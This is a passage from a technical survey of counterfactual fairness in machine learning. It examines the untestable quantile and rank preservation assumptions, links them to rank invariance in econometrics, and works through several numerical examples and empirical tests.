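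But the theorem takes the counterparts as given. Preserving ranks and reversing them produce different counterparts, even though both mappings are one-to-one. Zhou and colleagues therefore bound the effect of using the wrong counterparts. If the counterparts are off by at most ε, and the best prediction changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, then a person's predictions in the two worlds differ by at most Lε on average. For example, if each year of education changes the prediction by at most 0.05 and no counterpart is off by more than four years, the average difference is at most 0.2.

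The bound helps only if someone can put a limit on ε. If ranks actually reverse in the education example, the counterpart is off by four years for a person one standard deviation above the mean and by eight years for a person two standard deviations above it. The error has no upper limit because a normal distribution is unbounded.

Researchers cannot measure the size of the error from real data either. Zhou and colleagues say that the lack of true counterfactuals makes methods for counterfactual fairness hard to use and validate. They tested their own method on invented equations and on a simulated version of the law-school data. For the simulation, they fitted a generative model to the real records, drew artificial students whose counterfactual records they knew, and hid the counterfactual records from the predictors. In these data, a version of their method that also trains on estimated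 counterfactuals was more accurate and fairer than two earlier methods. On the invented equations, when they added the same fixed error to every counterfactual value, the earlier methods were fairer, but theirs was still the most accurate.

### Newer methods with a one-to-one link

*Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (Guldogan, Sarna and colleagues, 2025) extends counterfactual fairness to predictions that are sets of values, such as a range for a student's exam score. Conformal prediction uses a predictor's errors on past records to choose a set that contains the true value with a given probability, say 90 percent. Guldogan and colleagues measure how badly each candidate value fits the person's record under every value of A, and combine the results, for instance by averaging them. They prove that the sets contain the true value at the chosen rate, and that each person gets the same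 set whatever the value of A. As in Plečko and Meinshausen's theorem, only one of the two guarantees needs the assumption. The first requires only that the records are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The second also needs an invertible link between noise and features. If the assumed link is wrong, the sets still contain the true value 90 percent of the time, but a person's set may depend on her sex.

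*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies quantile matching to repeated decisions. Its example is a programme to reduce opioid misuse, in which a learning system decides each week whether a patient gets a short automated call, a longer one or a call from a counsellor. Some evidence suggests that Hispanic American patients report fewer pain conditions, perhaps for cultural reasons. The system might then underestimate their pain and assign them fewer calls from counsellors.

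An earlier method, *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (2025), computes a patient's initial counterfactual state by subtracting her own group's average and adding the other group's. This is correct if the noise is additive. Zhang and colleagues need only assume that each variable strictly increases with a single noise term in every group, and that this noise stays fixed when the attribute changes. They then prove quantile preservation, meaning that the patient's conditional quantile also stays the same, and bound the remaining unfairness of the learned policy. Both results depend on these assumptions.

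A fair predictor can also use ranks without assuming that people keep them. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, consider students whose coursework depends on ability, gender and chance. In their counterfactual world, a student keeps her ability but chance is redrawn, so counterfactual fairness means demographic parity among students of equal ability. The most accurate fair predictor ranks a student's predicted grade among students of her own gender and ability, finds the grade at that rank for each gender at that ability, and averages these grades, weighted by group size. It uses ranks because matching grades by rank minimises the squared error. Ability links the two worlds, and Generali Lince and colleagues assume that it is the same in both and that a known rule recovers it exactly from a student's features and gender.

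When a method relies on equations that increase with the noise, the direction of the noise's effect matters as much as the one-to-one link. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) tests this in simulations, where the true counterfactual values are known. Methods that assume a fixed direction performed well when more noise always meant a higher value. When the direction depended on the variable's direct causes, several of these methods had similarly large errors, and more flexible models did not solve the problem. A new method that estimates the direction got it right about 97 percent of the time and sharply reduced the errors.

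## Why neither observation nor experiment can confirm the assumption

Real data, unlike simulated data, contain no true counterfactual values, and Plečko and Meinshausen concede that the QPA is "not testable, not even in principle".

To prove this, it is enough to find two models that predict the same results for every possible observation and experiment but give different values for what a particular person would have had. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives the general rule that if two models of the same kind have the same interventional distributions but give different answers to a question, those distributions do not determine the answer.

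### What a perfect experiment would record

If an experimenter could assign sex at random before birth to a million people and later record their school grades without error, half of the records would show the distribution of E(0) and the other half the distribution of E(1). But no record would contain both values for the same person, and a larger experiment would only make the estimates of the two distributions more precise.

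In the admission example, the office's own records already show these two distributions, because nothing in the graph causes sex.

A crossover trial, in which each patient takes two drugs in turn, does not get around the problem, because it observes a patient on one drug in March and on the other in April. To treat the April result as what would have happened in March, one must assume that nothing else about the patient has changed. Such a trial is also impossible when the attribute is sex, since nobody can go through school a second time as the other sex.

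*Quantum oracles give an advantage for identifying classical counterfactuals* (2025) counts the missing information in the simplest case, where cause and effect have two values each. Suppose the admissions test is pass or fail. There are then four types of people: those who would pass as either sex, those who would fail as either sex, those who would pass only as a man and those who would pass only as a woman. The four shares add up to one, so only three can vary independently. The records give two numbers, the pass rates of women and of men, and an experiment gives the same two, which leaves one number unknown.

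*Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) gives a formula for this case. If 60 percent of women and 40 percent of men fail, and a share λ of people would fail as either sex, then the share whose result depends on their sex is

(0.6 − λ) + (0.4 − λ) = 1 − 2λ

The records are consistent with any λ from 0 to 0.4. Sex might therefore determine the result for anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of people. Wu and Wang's two groups of patients, with survival rates of 40 and 60 percent, correspond to λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.1.

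This is an instance of the Causal Hierarchy Theorem of Bareinboim and colleagues (2022). *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) states that, under this theorem, two models that agree at one of Pearl's three levels need not agree at a higher one. De Lara adds that for almost every model, in a precise mathematical sense, the graph and the data leave some counterfactuals undetermined.

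Researchers can answer some questions about potential outcomes. For example, they can estimate the average effect of sex on grades among people born in winter by comparing men and women born in winter, because sex does not affect the season of birth. They cannot estimate the average effect among women with a grade of 64 this way, because the grade is itself an outcome. They would need to know what grades those same women would have had as men. De Lara uses this contrast to separate group effects from individual ones.

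### A correlation that no data determine

The invented education example shows how much the answer can vary. The group with A = 0 had a mean of m₀ = 14 years and a standard deviation of s₀ = 2 years. The group with A = 1 had a mean of m₁ = 12 years and a standard deviation of s₁ = 1 year. The person with A = 1 had x = 13 years.

Suppose that the two potential outcomes X(0) and X(1) are jointly normal with correlation r. This correlation describes how closely people's education in one world tracks their education in the other. Given X(1) = x, the other value X(0) is normal with

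mean = m₀ + r · s₀ (x − m₁) / s₁

variance = s₀² (1 − r²)

The formula for the mean multiplies the person's distance from her own group's mean, measured in standard deviations, by r and then converts the result to the other group's scale. For this person, the mean is 14 + 2r and the variance is 4(1 − r²).

| Correlation r | Mean of her counterfactual education | Standard deviation | Chance that it exceeds her actual 13 years |
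|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (QPA true) | 16 years | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 15 years | 1.73 | 88% |
| 0 | 14 years | 2 | 69% |
| −1 | 12 years | 0 | 0% |

If r = 1, having A = 1 cost her three years of education. If r = −1, it gained her one.

Every row fits the same data. In the group with A = 1, the conditional means 14 + 2r(x − 12) average 14 and have a variance of 4r². Adding the remaining variance of 4(1 − r²) gives a total variance of 4 for any r. Under do(A = 0), the group would therefore have a mean of 14 and a standard deviation of 2 in every row, and the average gain would be two years.

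More data would not help, because r does not appear in the probability of any record. The probability of a record with A = 0 depends on m₀ and s₀, and that of a record with A = 1 depends on m₁ and s₁. Suppose two analysts have different beliefs about r, and those beliefs are independent of their beliefs about the means and standard deviations. After updating on a billion records, their beliefs about r would be unchanged. The data can provide at most a range of possible answers.

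Silva also uses jointly normal potential outcomes and points out that only their correlation stays undetermined. For means and variances of 1, Silva's note gives the conditional mean as rx, but it should be 1 + r(x − 1), since rx is the formula for means of zero. The error does not affect Silva's conclusion.

De Lara describes a procedure that extends the argument to distributions that are not normal. The analyst gives each person a standard normal score in each world, chooses how the scores are correlated across worlds, and converts each score to the value at the same rank in that world's distribution. The conversion uses only distributions that the analyst can estimate, but the correlation is purely a choice. Choosing equal scores in all worlds gives quantile preservation.

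### Three models of one drug trial

De Lara constructs three models that make the same predictions about an imaginary drug trial. The experimenter assigns each patient a random dose t between 0 and 10. Health is then normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14), which is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. A patient called Alice received a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5, far below the average for that dose. What would her score have been at a dose of 6?

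- In the first model, health is m(t) plus a noise term that stays the same at every dose. Alice keeps her rank and would have scored about 6.9.
- In the second, the noise changes sign when the dose goes above 5. Alice's bad luck becomes good luck, and she would have scored about 12.6.
- In the third, each dose has its own noise term, and the noise is more strongly correlated between similar doses. The correlation between doses 4 and 6 is about 0.61, so Alice would have scored about 8.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

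All three models give the same distribution of health at every dose, so no trial of any size could distinguish them. Raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves average health by 1.9 points in all of them, but the increase helps every patient equally in the first model and makes about one patient in six worse off in the second.

### Shared noise and preserved ranks

Pearl's three-step procedure keeps a person's noise fixed, whereas the QPA keeps her rank fixed. In the preprint, Plečko and Meinshausen call the QPA equivalent to Pearl's assumption of equal noise. In the journal version, they limit this claim to equations with additive noise.

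A small model shows why the first statement was too broad. Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let

X = U when A = 0

X = 1 − U when A = 1

Suppose U is uniform on [0, 1], with X = U when A = 0 and X = 1 − U when A = 1. Each person has the same noise U in the actual and counterfactual worlds, but changing A reverses every rank. For someone with A = 1 and X = 0.9, abduction gives U = 0.1, so with A = 0 this person would have had X = 0.1. The quantile preservation assumption gives 0.9 instead, because X is uniform in both groups and the person is at the 0.9 quantile.

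An experiment on this population would show that A has no effect on the distribution of X. The fairadapt method would leave X unchanged for everyone, and a predictor that outputs X would satisfy demographic parity. Yet changing A would move a person's value of X up or down by 0.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Such a pattern could arise if U measures assertiveness, X is a manager's rating, and managers reward assertiveness in one sex but penalise it to the same degree in the other. Nearly every employee would have received a different rating had they been the other sex, but the two sexes would have identical ratings overall.

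An analyst who measured assertiveness would discover the pattern. Tests of rank invariance in economics use extra variables of this kind, and they can sometimes show that people do not keep their ranks, but they cannot confirm that people do. Once the analyst adds an arrow from assertiveness to ratings, an employee's conditional quantile becomes her rank among equally assertive colleagues of her sex, and it is again unknown whether she would keep that rank.

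Ranks can also stay the same when the noise changes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation*, give an example with a background variable Z. The outcome is Z/2 + U₀ without treatment and Z + U₁ with it, where U₁ is the cube of U₀. Cubing changes the noise but keeps its order, so people with the same Z have the same ranking with or without treatment.

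Wu and colleagues use this example to show that rank preservation is a weaker assumption than the usual combination of shared noise and an outcome that is strictly monotonic in the noise. But their wording allows the outcome to rise with the noise under one treatment and fall with it under the other. The model with U and 1 − U then satisfies both conditions and still reverses the ranks. The result requires the outcome to change in the same direction with the noise under both treatments.

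With that condition, shared noise implies preserved ranks even if the noise isn't additive. In the education example, one can write X as 14 + 2N when A = 0 and 12 + N when A = 1, where N is standard normal. The noise isn't additive because it has a larger effect when A = 0, but anyone who keeps the same N keeps the same rank. The journal version's restriction to additive noise is therefore sufficient but stricter than necessary.

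| Value when A = 0 | Value when A = 1 | Same noise in both worlds? | Same rank in both worlds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 + 2N | 12 + N | Yes | Yes |
| U | 1 − U | Yes | No |
| Z/2 + U₀ | Z + U₀³ | No | Yes, among people with the same Z |
| 14 + 2N₀ | 12 + N₁, with N₁ independent of N₀ | No | No |

The first and last rows produce identical data.

The usual notation makes the assumption easy to overlook. Silva remarks that an equation such as X = A + ε can confuse even experts. In this equation, the same noise value ε applies in every world. If each value of A instead had its own noise term, with the same distribution, no experiment could detect the difference, although it matters for counterfactual fairness. De Lara notes that an analyst can't explore other possibilities by adjusting the coefficients of an additive model, because this changes the distributions but leaves everyone's rank the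 same across worlds.

### Rewriting a model in increasing form

Plečko and Meinshausen state that, for continuous variables, one can assume "without limitation of generality" that each variable increases with its noise term. In Appendix J of the journal version, they show how to rewrite any equation in this form:

1. Fix the values of the variable's direct causes. The variable now depends only on its noise U, through some function g*(U).
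2. Let F be the cumulative distribution function of g*(U).
3. Define a new noise term Ũ = F(g*(U)). This is the person's rank, so it is uniform between 0 and 1.
4. Replace the equation with F⁻¹(Ũ). This function increases with Ũ and gives the same value as before.

The rewriting is correct for any one set of values of the direct causes. But F generally depends on those values, and so does the rule that turns the old noise into the new noise.

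In the model with U and 1 − U, the rewriting gives Ũ = U when A = 0 and Ũ = 1 − U when A = 1. The equation becomes X = Ũ in both groups. Consider again the person whose original noise is 0.1:

| | Original noise U | Value of X | New noise Ũ |
|---|---|---|---|
| With A = 1 (actual) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| With A = 0 (original model) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With A = 0 (rewritten model, Ũ held fixed) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

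The original model gives a counterfactual value of 0.1. An analyst who rewrites the model and applies Pearl's procedure to the new noise gets 0.9, even though every observational and interventional distribution stays the same.

The only difference Appendix J mentions between the two forms is that several values of the old noise may correspond to one value of the new noise. This is accurate as long as the direct causes stay fixed, but a counterfactual changes them.

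De Lara warns against the phrase "without loss of generality" in work on counterfactuals and cites Plečko and Meinshausen's article as an example. On this view, the only valid reason to choose a particular form of the equations is that one has chosen the counterfactuals it implies.

The criticism concerns the presentation, not the theorem, which lists the QPA as a separate condition. In the preprint, Plečko and Meinshausen also say that one could keep the same distributions and define a different counterfactual model by changing how those distributions are joined. But a reader might take the increasing form to be a technical convenience and equal noise to be standard practice. Together these two assumptions amount to the QPA, so this reader would accept a substantial claim about individuals without noticing.

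Loftus and colleagues use a similar rewriting to argue that counterfactuals require untestable assumptions. They write a variable as its quantile function applied to a uniform noise term U, then replace U with g(U) for some invertible function g and adjust the equation to match. As printed, the argument uses the same g for every value of the cause A, which only renames the noise and leaves everyone's counterfactual values unchanged. To change the counterfactuals, g must differ between values of A, for example by leaving U alone when A = 0 and turning it into 1 − U when A = 1. With this change, they can correctly conclude that equations with the same interventional distributions can imply different joint distributions of the potential outcomes.

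### Which assumptions can be tested

Kusner and colleagues write that structural equations are in general unfalsifiable, even with interventional data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distributions. They recommend testing whatever is testable and treating the rest as "conjectures formulated according to the best of our knowledge". Such a model remains provisional because later measurements of a hidden variable may contradict it.

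The assumptions behind fairadapt differ a good deal in this respect:

| Assumption in the admission example | What could count against it |
|---|---|
| Sex has no causes in the graph and is unrelated to traits it does not affect | Records that show, for instance, different ages among male and female applicants |
| Sex affects later success only through education and the test score | Records in which men and women with the same education and test score differ in success |
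| Education affects the test score, and no hidden factor affects both | An experiment that assigns extra schooling at random |
| The distribution of grades among men is the one that would result if everyone were male | An experiment that assigns sex at random |
| A person keeps her conditional quantiles when sex changes | Nothing, if the graph is complete |
| The noise in a woman's actual education is independent of the noise in the test score she would have had as a man | Nothing |

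The last of these matters when education is a resolving variable.

Tests based on records usually check several assumptions at once. If men and women with the same education and test score differ in success, the graph may be missing an arrow from sex to success, or a hidden factor may affect both the test score and success. The records alone may not show which explanation is correct.

To look for a hidden common cause of education and the test score, an experimenter could offer an extra year of schooling by lottery. If there is none, people of the same sex with the same amount of education should score equally well on average, whether they got that education through the lottery or in the usual way. If the lottery group scores worse, people who stay in school longer probably have some other advantage, such as talent.

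Experiments on A itself are harder. De Lara notes that many researchers regard arrows from sex or race as unfalsifiable because they can't conceive of assigning these attributes at random. Even if researchers agreed on a way to randomise race and ran the experiment, they would learn how race affects the distribution of every other variable, but not how any one participant would have fared with a different race. This obstacle to testing the QPA would remain even if every experiment were possible.

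The same problem arises for the noise terms. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) points out that nobody can observe the noise under two interventions at once, so any claim about its joint distribution is unfalsifiable in principle. The methods it reviews, which infer causal graphs from data, do not depend on such a claim. An office could therefore have excellent evidence for its causal graph but none for the quantile preservation assumption.

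Data can, however, show that a predictor is unfair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that in the Berkeley example, if there are no hidden common causes, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. This is because if each person would get the same prediction in both worlds, the predictions must have the same distribution in both. The rule that averages grades and test scores gives women a mean prediction of 50 and men a mean of 57, so some applicants would have received a different prediction as the other sex, no matter how the two worlds are linked.

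Parity does not imply counterfactual fairness. If a predictor outputs how many standard deviations a person's education is above her own group's mean, parity holds for every r. The person with 13 years of education gets a prediction of 1, but in the other world her prediction would have a mean of r and a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), so she is certain to get the same prediction only if r = 1.

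## The same assumption in economics and machine learning, and tests of it

Decades before anyone applied the idea to fairness, economists assumed that people keep their ranks. They call this assumption rank invariance and use it to study treatments such as job training, where nobody observes the same worker's earnings both with and without the training. Because a person has more than one rank, economists have published tests that can, and sometimes do, reject the assumption, even though Plečko and Meinshausen call the QPA untestable.

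### Rank invariance

In 1974, the statisticians Doksum and Lehmann each proposed comparing the distributions of an outcome with and without a treatment at the same rank. The quantile treatment effect at rank τ is

q₁(τ) − q₀(τ)

where q₁ and q₀ are the quantile functions of the outcome with and without the treatment. This is a single-world quantity. In the earlier education example, moving from A = 1 to A = 0 adds one year of education at the 0.16 quantile, two at the median and three at the 0.84 quantile.

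Under rank invariance, these differences are effects on individual people, so everyone at the 0.84 quantile would gain exactly three years. Chernozhukov, Hansen and Wüthrich (2020), in *Instrumental Variable Quantile Regression*, trace one interpretation of the rank to Doksum, who thought of it as a person's "proneness", as in "prone to learn fast". A treatment may change how much this trait affects the outcome, but people rank the same on it with or without the treatment.

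The two outcome distributions determine the whole distribution of individual effects under rank invariance, but give only a range for the size of these effects without it. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) cites a standard result that gives the lower end of this range, which is that the average squared difference between quantiles never exceeds the average squared effect on individuals. The average squared effect is largest when ranks reverse. In the education example, it is 5 if people keep their ranks, 9 if their ranks in the two worlds are unrelated, and 13 if ranks reverse.

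Heckman, Smith and Clements examined the assumption in 1997 with data from an experiment on job training in the United States. They wanted to know whether the programme harmed some participants, which an average effect cannot show. They concluded that perfect positive dependence between earnings with and without training "produces estimates of impact distributions that are not credible", as Dong and Shen (2015) report in *Testing for Rank Invariance or Similarity in Program Evaluation*.

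### Rank similarity

Chance alone can break rank invariance. Dong and Shen imagine giving a test to a group of students and to their exact clones. Being a clone has no effect on ability, but a student and her clone may get different scores because one is luckier. If the two could repeat the test endlessly, their ranks would have the same distribution.

In *An IV Model of Quantile Treatment Effects*, Chernozhukov and Hansen (2005) need only this weaker condition, called rank similarity. It requires that, among people with the same lasting traits, ranks have the same distribution with and without the treatment. A person's rank may differ between the two worlds, but only by luck.

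The education example shows how much weaker rank similarity is than rank invariance. Education was 14 + 2N when A = 0 and 12 + N when A = 1. Suppose each world now has its own N, equal to √r · V + √(1 − r) · e, where V is a lasting trait and e is luck drawn separately in each world. V and the two draws of e are independent standard normals, so the correlation between a person's education in the two worlds is r. Rank similarity holds for every r from 0 to 1, but rank invariance holds only for r = 1. Someone with A = 1 and 13 years of education would have had 14 + 2r years on average with A = 0, so rank similarity allows any average from 14 to 16 years.

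Economists find rank similarity useful because people often choose their treatment. If ambitious workers are more likely to sign up for training, the earnings of trained workers do not show what everyone would earn with training. Chernozhukov and Hansen solve this problem with an instrument, such as a lottery for training places, that affects who gets the treatment but does not otherwise influence the outcome. Under rank similarity, among both lottery winners and losers, a share τ of workers must earn no more than the τ quantile of potential earnings for their own state, trained or untrained. This gives two equations for the two unknown quantiles.

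| | Rank invariance | Rank similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile treatment effects when people choose their treatment | Yes, with a suitable instrument | Yes, with a suitable instrument |
| Average effect for people with given traits | Yes, if their distribution of ranks is known | Yes, if their distribution of ranks is known |
| One person's outcome in the other world | Yes | No |

An admissions office has no selection problem of this kind, since nobody chooses their sex and the records already show both distributions. It needs the result in the last row of the table, which only rank invariance provides. If the office matched quantiles and only rank similarity held, people with the same lasting trait would face the same distribution of predictions in both worlds, but a particular woman's prediction could still change with her sex. This would not satisfy counterfactual fairness, which conditions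 on her actual record, including the effects of luck.

Even rank similarity can fail, as in Chernozhukov and colleagues' example of 401(k) plans, American retirement accounts to which some employers add money. Suppose that a person's rank in wealth depends only on how much she likes to save if she has no plan, but also on how generous her employer is if she has one. People with the same taste for saving then have the same rank without the plan but different ranks with it.

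Han and Xu (2025), in *On Quantile Treatment Effects, Rank Similarity, and Variation of Instrumental Variables*, also consider the condition restrictive. They show that under it, if one group has higher outcomes than another at every quantile with the treatment, it also does without the treatment, and vice versa. They assume only one direction of a slightly more general rule, which allows ranks to be noisier in one of the two worlds. With this weaker assumption, they can use the data to find a range for the treatment effects instead of a single value.

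### How the tests work

If a treatment leaves everyone's rank unchanged, it also leaves unchanged the distribution of ranks among, say, people who finished high school. Researchers can check this without seeing anyone in both worlds:

1. Rank treated people among the treated and untreated people among the untreated.
2. Choose a covariate, meaning a recorded trait, that the treatment cannot have affected, such as schooling completed before a training course.
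3. Among people with the same value of the covariate, compare the ranks of the treated with those of the untreated.

If a lottery assigned the treatment, the two groups differ only by chance. A difference in their ranks larger than chance would explain shows that some people's ranks changed. Rank similarity also implies that the two groups' ranks differ only by chance, so such a result refutes both assumptions.

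Dong and Shen's 2018 test compares the shares of people at or below several quantiles. They applied it to the same job-training experiment that Heckman, Smith and Clements used, with 6,102 women and 5,102 men. The outcome was earnings over the 30 months after the lottery, and the covariates included schooling, recent employment, marital status and age. Not everyone offered training took it, so they used the lottery as the instrument, and the ranks refer to people who trained only because of the offer. As a check, they repeated the test with age as the outcome, since training cannot change anyone's rank in age.

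| Test | p-value, women | p-value, men |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, 15 quantiles together | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Earnings, mean rank | 0.098 | 0.009 |
| Age, 15 quantiles together | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| Age, mean rank | 0.683 | 0.736 |

The first row probably overstates the evidence. The test for women combines 1,544 comparisons, and Dong and Shen used 2,000 random resamples of the data to estimate how the errors in those comparisons vary together. With so few resamples for so many comparisons, the usual normal approximation suggests that the test statistic would be more than four times too large even if nobody's rank changed. The check on age used only 525 comparisons for women, so it would not reveal the full problem.

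The tests of mean ranks involve about a hundred comparisons or fewer, so they largely avoid this problem. They give fairly strong evidence of rank changes among men and weaker evidence among women. Dong and Shen point out that a test of means can miss changes confined to part of the distribution. When they tested one quantile at a time, they found changes in women's ranks mainly near the bottom.

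The result for men affects how to interpret the quantile treatment effects. At the 0.15 quantile of men's earnings, training added an estimated $249, with a standard error of $713. Under rank invariance, one would conclude that training did little for the lowest-earning men. If ranks change, some of these men may have gained a lot while others lost.

In *Testing Rank Similarity*, Frandsen and Lefgren (2018) developed a regression-based test and applied it to Project STAR, an experiment in Tennessee that randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. They found systematic changes in rank. Dong and Shen reached the same conclusion from kindergarten test scores, using the child's sex and the teacher's experience as covariates (p = 0.007 for small classes against regular ones without a teacher's aide). If every child had kept their rank, the gap in ranks between boys and girls would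 have been the same in both types of class, but boys ranked further below girls in regular classes than in small ones.

Passing such a test does not establish rank invariance. If the covariate is unrelated to the outcome, the test cannot detect any change in ranks, because each group has the same distribution of ranks in both worlds even if everyone's rank reverses. Even with a useful covariate, the test can still miss changes that cancel out within each group. Dong and Shen prove that passing would establish rank similarity if people with the same covariates and the same rank also had the same distribution of unobserved traits in both worlds, but they add that this condition is essentially untestable.

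### Overall and conditional ranks

The tests described so far concern overall ranks, which compare a person with everyone in the same treatment state. (Dong and Shen analysed men and women separately, so their earnings ranks are overall ranks within each sex.) A conditional rank compares the person only with people who share certain characteristics. The two ranks can differ widely. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that someone who saves less than 90 percent of people with an income of 200,000 dollars may still save more than most people overall.

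Suppose that a score X depends on a background trait W, on luck e and on the protected attribute A. Let W and e be independent standard normals that are unaffected by A and unrelated to it, and let

X(0) = W + e

X(1) = 2W + e

For example, W could be parents' education on a standardised scale, which helps people with A = 1 twice as much.

Among people with W = 1, the score is above the group median of zero for 84 percent of those with A = 0 and for 98 percent of those with A = 1. If people kept their overall ranks, the two percentages would be the same. Anyone who records W can therefore show that people don't all keep their overall ranks. At least 14 percent of people with W = 1 would be on different sides of the median in the two worlds.

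In this model, people still keep their ranks conditional on W. Among people with the same W, the score has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and a person's rank depends only on e, which is the same in both worlds. But the coupling problem also arises among people with the same W, because if X(1) were 2W − e instead, the records would look exactly the same and every conditional rank would reverse.

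Now take two people with A = 1 and a score of 3, one with W = 1 and the other with W = 2. Each of the following methods gives a different answer for their scores with A = 0:

| What stays the same | Score with A = 0 if W = 1 | Score with A = 0 if W = 2 | Compatible with records that include W? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rank | 1.90 | 1.90 | No |
| Rank conditional on W | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Nothing: conditional ranks reverse | 0 | 3 | Yes |

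In the first row, the standard deviation of the score is √5 when A = 1 and √2 when A = 0, so a score of 3 becomes 3 × √2/√5 = 1.90. In the second row, the person with W = 1 has e = 3 − 2 = 1 and would have scored 1 + 1 = 2. The person with W = 2 has e = 3 − 4 = −1 and would have scored 2 − 1 = 1.

The QPA preserves ranks conditional on a variable's direct causes, so the causal graph determines which row applies. The method uses the first row if the graph contains only A → X, and the second if it also contains W → X. An office that admits everyone with a changed score of at least 1.5 would admit both people under the smaller graph but only the one with W = 1 under the larger one.

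The smaller graph satisfies the rule against hidden common causes, because W affects only X. The population guarantee also holds, since the changed scores have the same distribution in both groups whichever graph is used. But the smaller graph gives both people the wrong counterfactual score. Leaving out a cause can therefore make every individual's counterfactual score wrong without affecting demographic parity.

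The QPA is therefore untestable only relative to a graph that includes every cause whose influence depends on A. If the graph omits such a cause, measuring it can refute the assumption, as with assertiveness in the earlier example of managers' ratings. Once the graph includes that cause, testing the assumption again requires another covariate. Dong and Shen note the same limit in their own test, which can examine conditional ranks only with covariates outside the conditioning set. So they do not regard it as a test of Chernozhukov and Hansen's model, which assumes rank similarity only after conditioning on all relevant covariates.

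In their preprint, Plečko and Meinshausen call their counterfactual model "not empirically verifiable". This is true for any graph that leaves some noise, but "not testable" is too strong when the graph is incomplete. In the admission example, an office could compare the ranks of women and men whose parents have the same education. If the ranks differed, the office would know that its software was computing the wrong fair twins.

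### Rank preservation in machine learning

Wu and colleagues present rank preservation as a new basis for predicting an individual's counterfactual outcome. Their preprint cites Heckman, Smith and Clements and also Chernozhukov and Hansen, but not Plečko and Meinshausen.

Wu and colleagues define the assumption through Kendall's rank correlation, which compares people in pairs. A pair is concordant if the person with the higher outcome in one world also has the higher outcome in the other, and discordant if the two change places. For n people without ties, the coefficient is

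ρ = 2(C − D) / (n(n − 1))

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. Four people form six pairs, so if one pair changes places, ρ = 2(5 − 1)/12 = 0.67. Rank preservation means that ρ = 1 among people with the same background variables Z, however many people one compares. If the two outcomes are jointly normal with an ordinary correlation of 0.5, one pair in three changes places.

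Researchers usually calculate Kendall's coefficient from paired data. Here, each pair consists of one person's values in two worlds, and only one of those worlds is observed, so nobody can calculate it. The definition restates the assumption in familiar terms but does not make it easier to check.

If ρ = 1, a person's counterfactual outcome is the value at her rank among people who have the same Z but received the other treatment. This is the QPA for a single outcome when the treatment does not affect the outcome's other direct causes.

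Earlier machine-learning methods assumed that a person's noise is the same in both worlds (homogeneity) and that the outcome is strictly monotonic in the noise. Wu and colleagues call rank preservation strictly weaker than these assumptions in the preprint and "not stronger" in the abstract of the published version. Both claims hold only if the noise moves the outcome in the same direction under both treatments.

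With that correction, rank preservation is weaker only in what it requires of the noise. In the cubed-noise example, homogeneity fails because U₁ = U₀³. Writing the outcome with treatment as Z + U₀³, with U₀ as the noise in both worlds, makes homogeneity and strict monotonicity hold without changing anyone's outcomes. The same relabelling works for any continuous outcome if people keep their ranks, because the rank can serve as the noise. For continuous outcomes, the two sets of assumptions allow the same counterfactuals.

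The practical contribution is a new way to estimate the counterfactual. Earlier work first estimated each person's rank and then the value at that rank. Wu and colleagues instead find the number t that minimises

E[|Y′ − t| given Z] + t · E[sign(Y − y) given Z]

where y is the person's actual outcome, Y is the outcome under her actual treatment, Y′ is the outcome under the other treatment, and the sign is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. The slope of this expression is 2(F′(t) − F(y)), where F and F′ are the distribution functions of Y and Y′ among people with the same Z. It is zero when t has the same rank as y. Each expectation involves only one potential outcome, so the data can supply both, but for the same reason the result does not depend on how the two outcomes are linked.

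In the main simulations, Wu and colleagues drew U₀ from a standard normal distribution and set U₁ = αU₀. When α is positive, everyone keeps their rank among people with the same Z. With 40 background variables, the typical error in estimating a person's treatment effect was about 3.7 for the new method and above 4.1 for the best earlier one. The simulations show that the method estimates counterfactuals more accurately than earlier methods when its assumption is true.

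They cannot show that the assumption is true of real people. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, setting U₁ = −αU₀ would produce data with the same distribution but reverse everyone's rank. Even with unlimited data, the method's typical error would then be 2α for untreated people and 2 for treated people, instead of zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested their method on two standard data sets. The first, on 747 infants in a health programme, is partly synthetic. On infants left out of the training data, the new method's error in estimating individual effects was 1.50, about the same as the 1.48 of an earlier method called CFQP.

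The second data set covers 3,212 people from a job-training programme. It contains no counterfactual outcomes, so Wu and colleagues measured the error in the estimated average effect on trained people, and how well people would fare if only those with a predicted benefit received training. The new method did best on both measures for people whose data were not used to fit it. But both measures are single-world quantities, so they would be the same whether or not people kept their ranks.

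## Discrete variables and several variables at once

For a discrete variable, such as whether an applicant passed a test, the records show only an interval that contains each person's rank. When several variables are considered together, two applicants may have no clear order, for example if one has better grades and the other has a better test score.

### A lottery among people with the same record

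Plečko and Meinshausen use an example with a single yes-or-no variable X, which equals 1 for 50 percent of people with A = 0 and 40 percent of people with A = 1. Suppose X = 1 means passing a test.

The 60 percent who failed in the group with A = 1 have ranks from 0 to 0.6, and those who failed in the group with A = 0 have ranks from 0 to 0.5. Under the QPA, a person with A = 1 who failed would also have failed with A = 0 if her rank is below 0.5, but would have passed if it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The second case applies to (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6 = 1/6 of the people with A = 1 who failed. People with A = 1 who passed have ranks above 0.6, so they would also have passed with A = 0.

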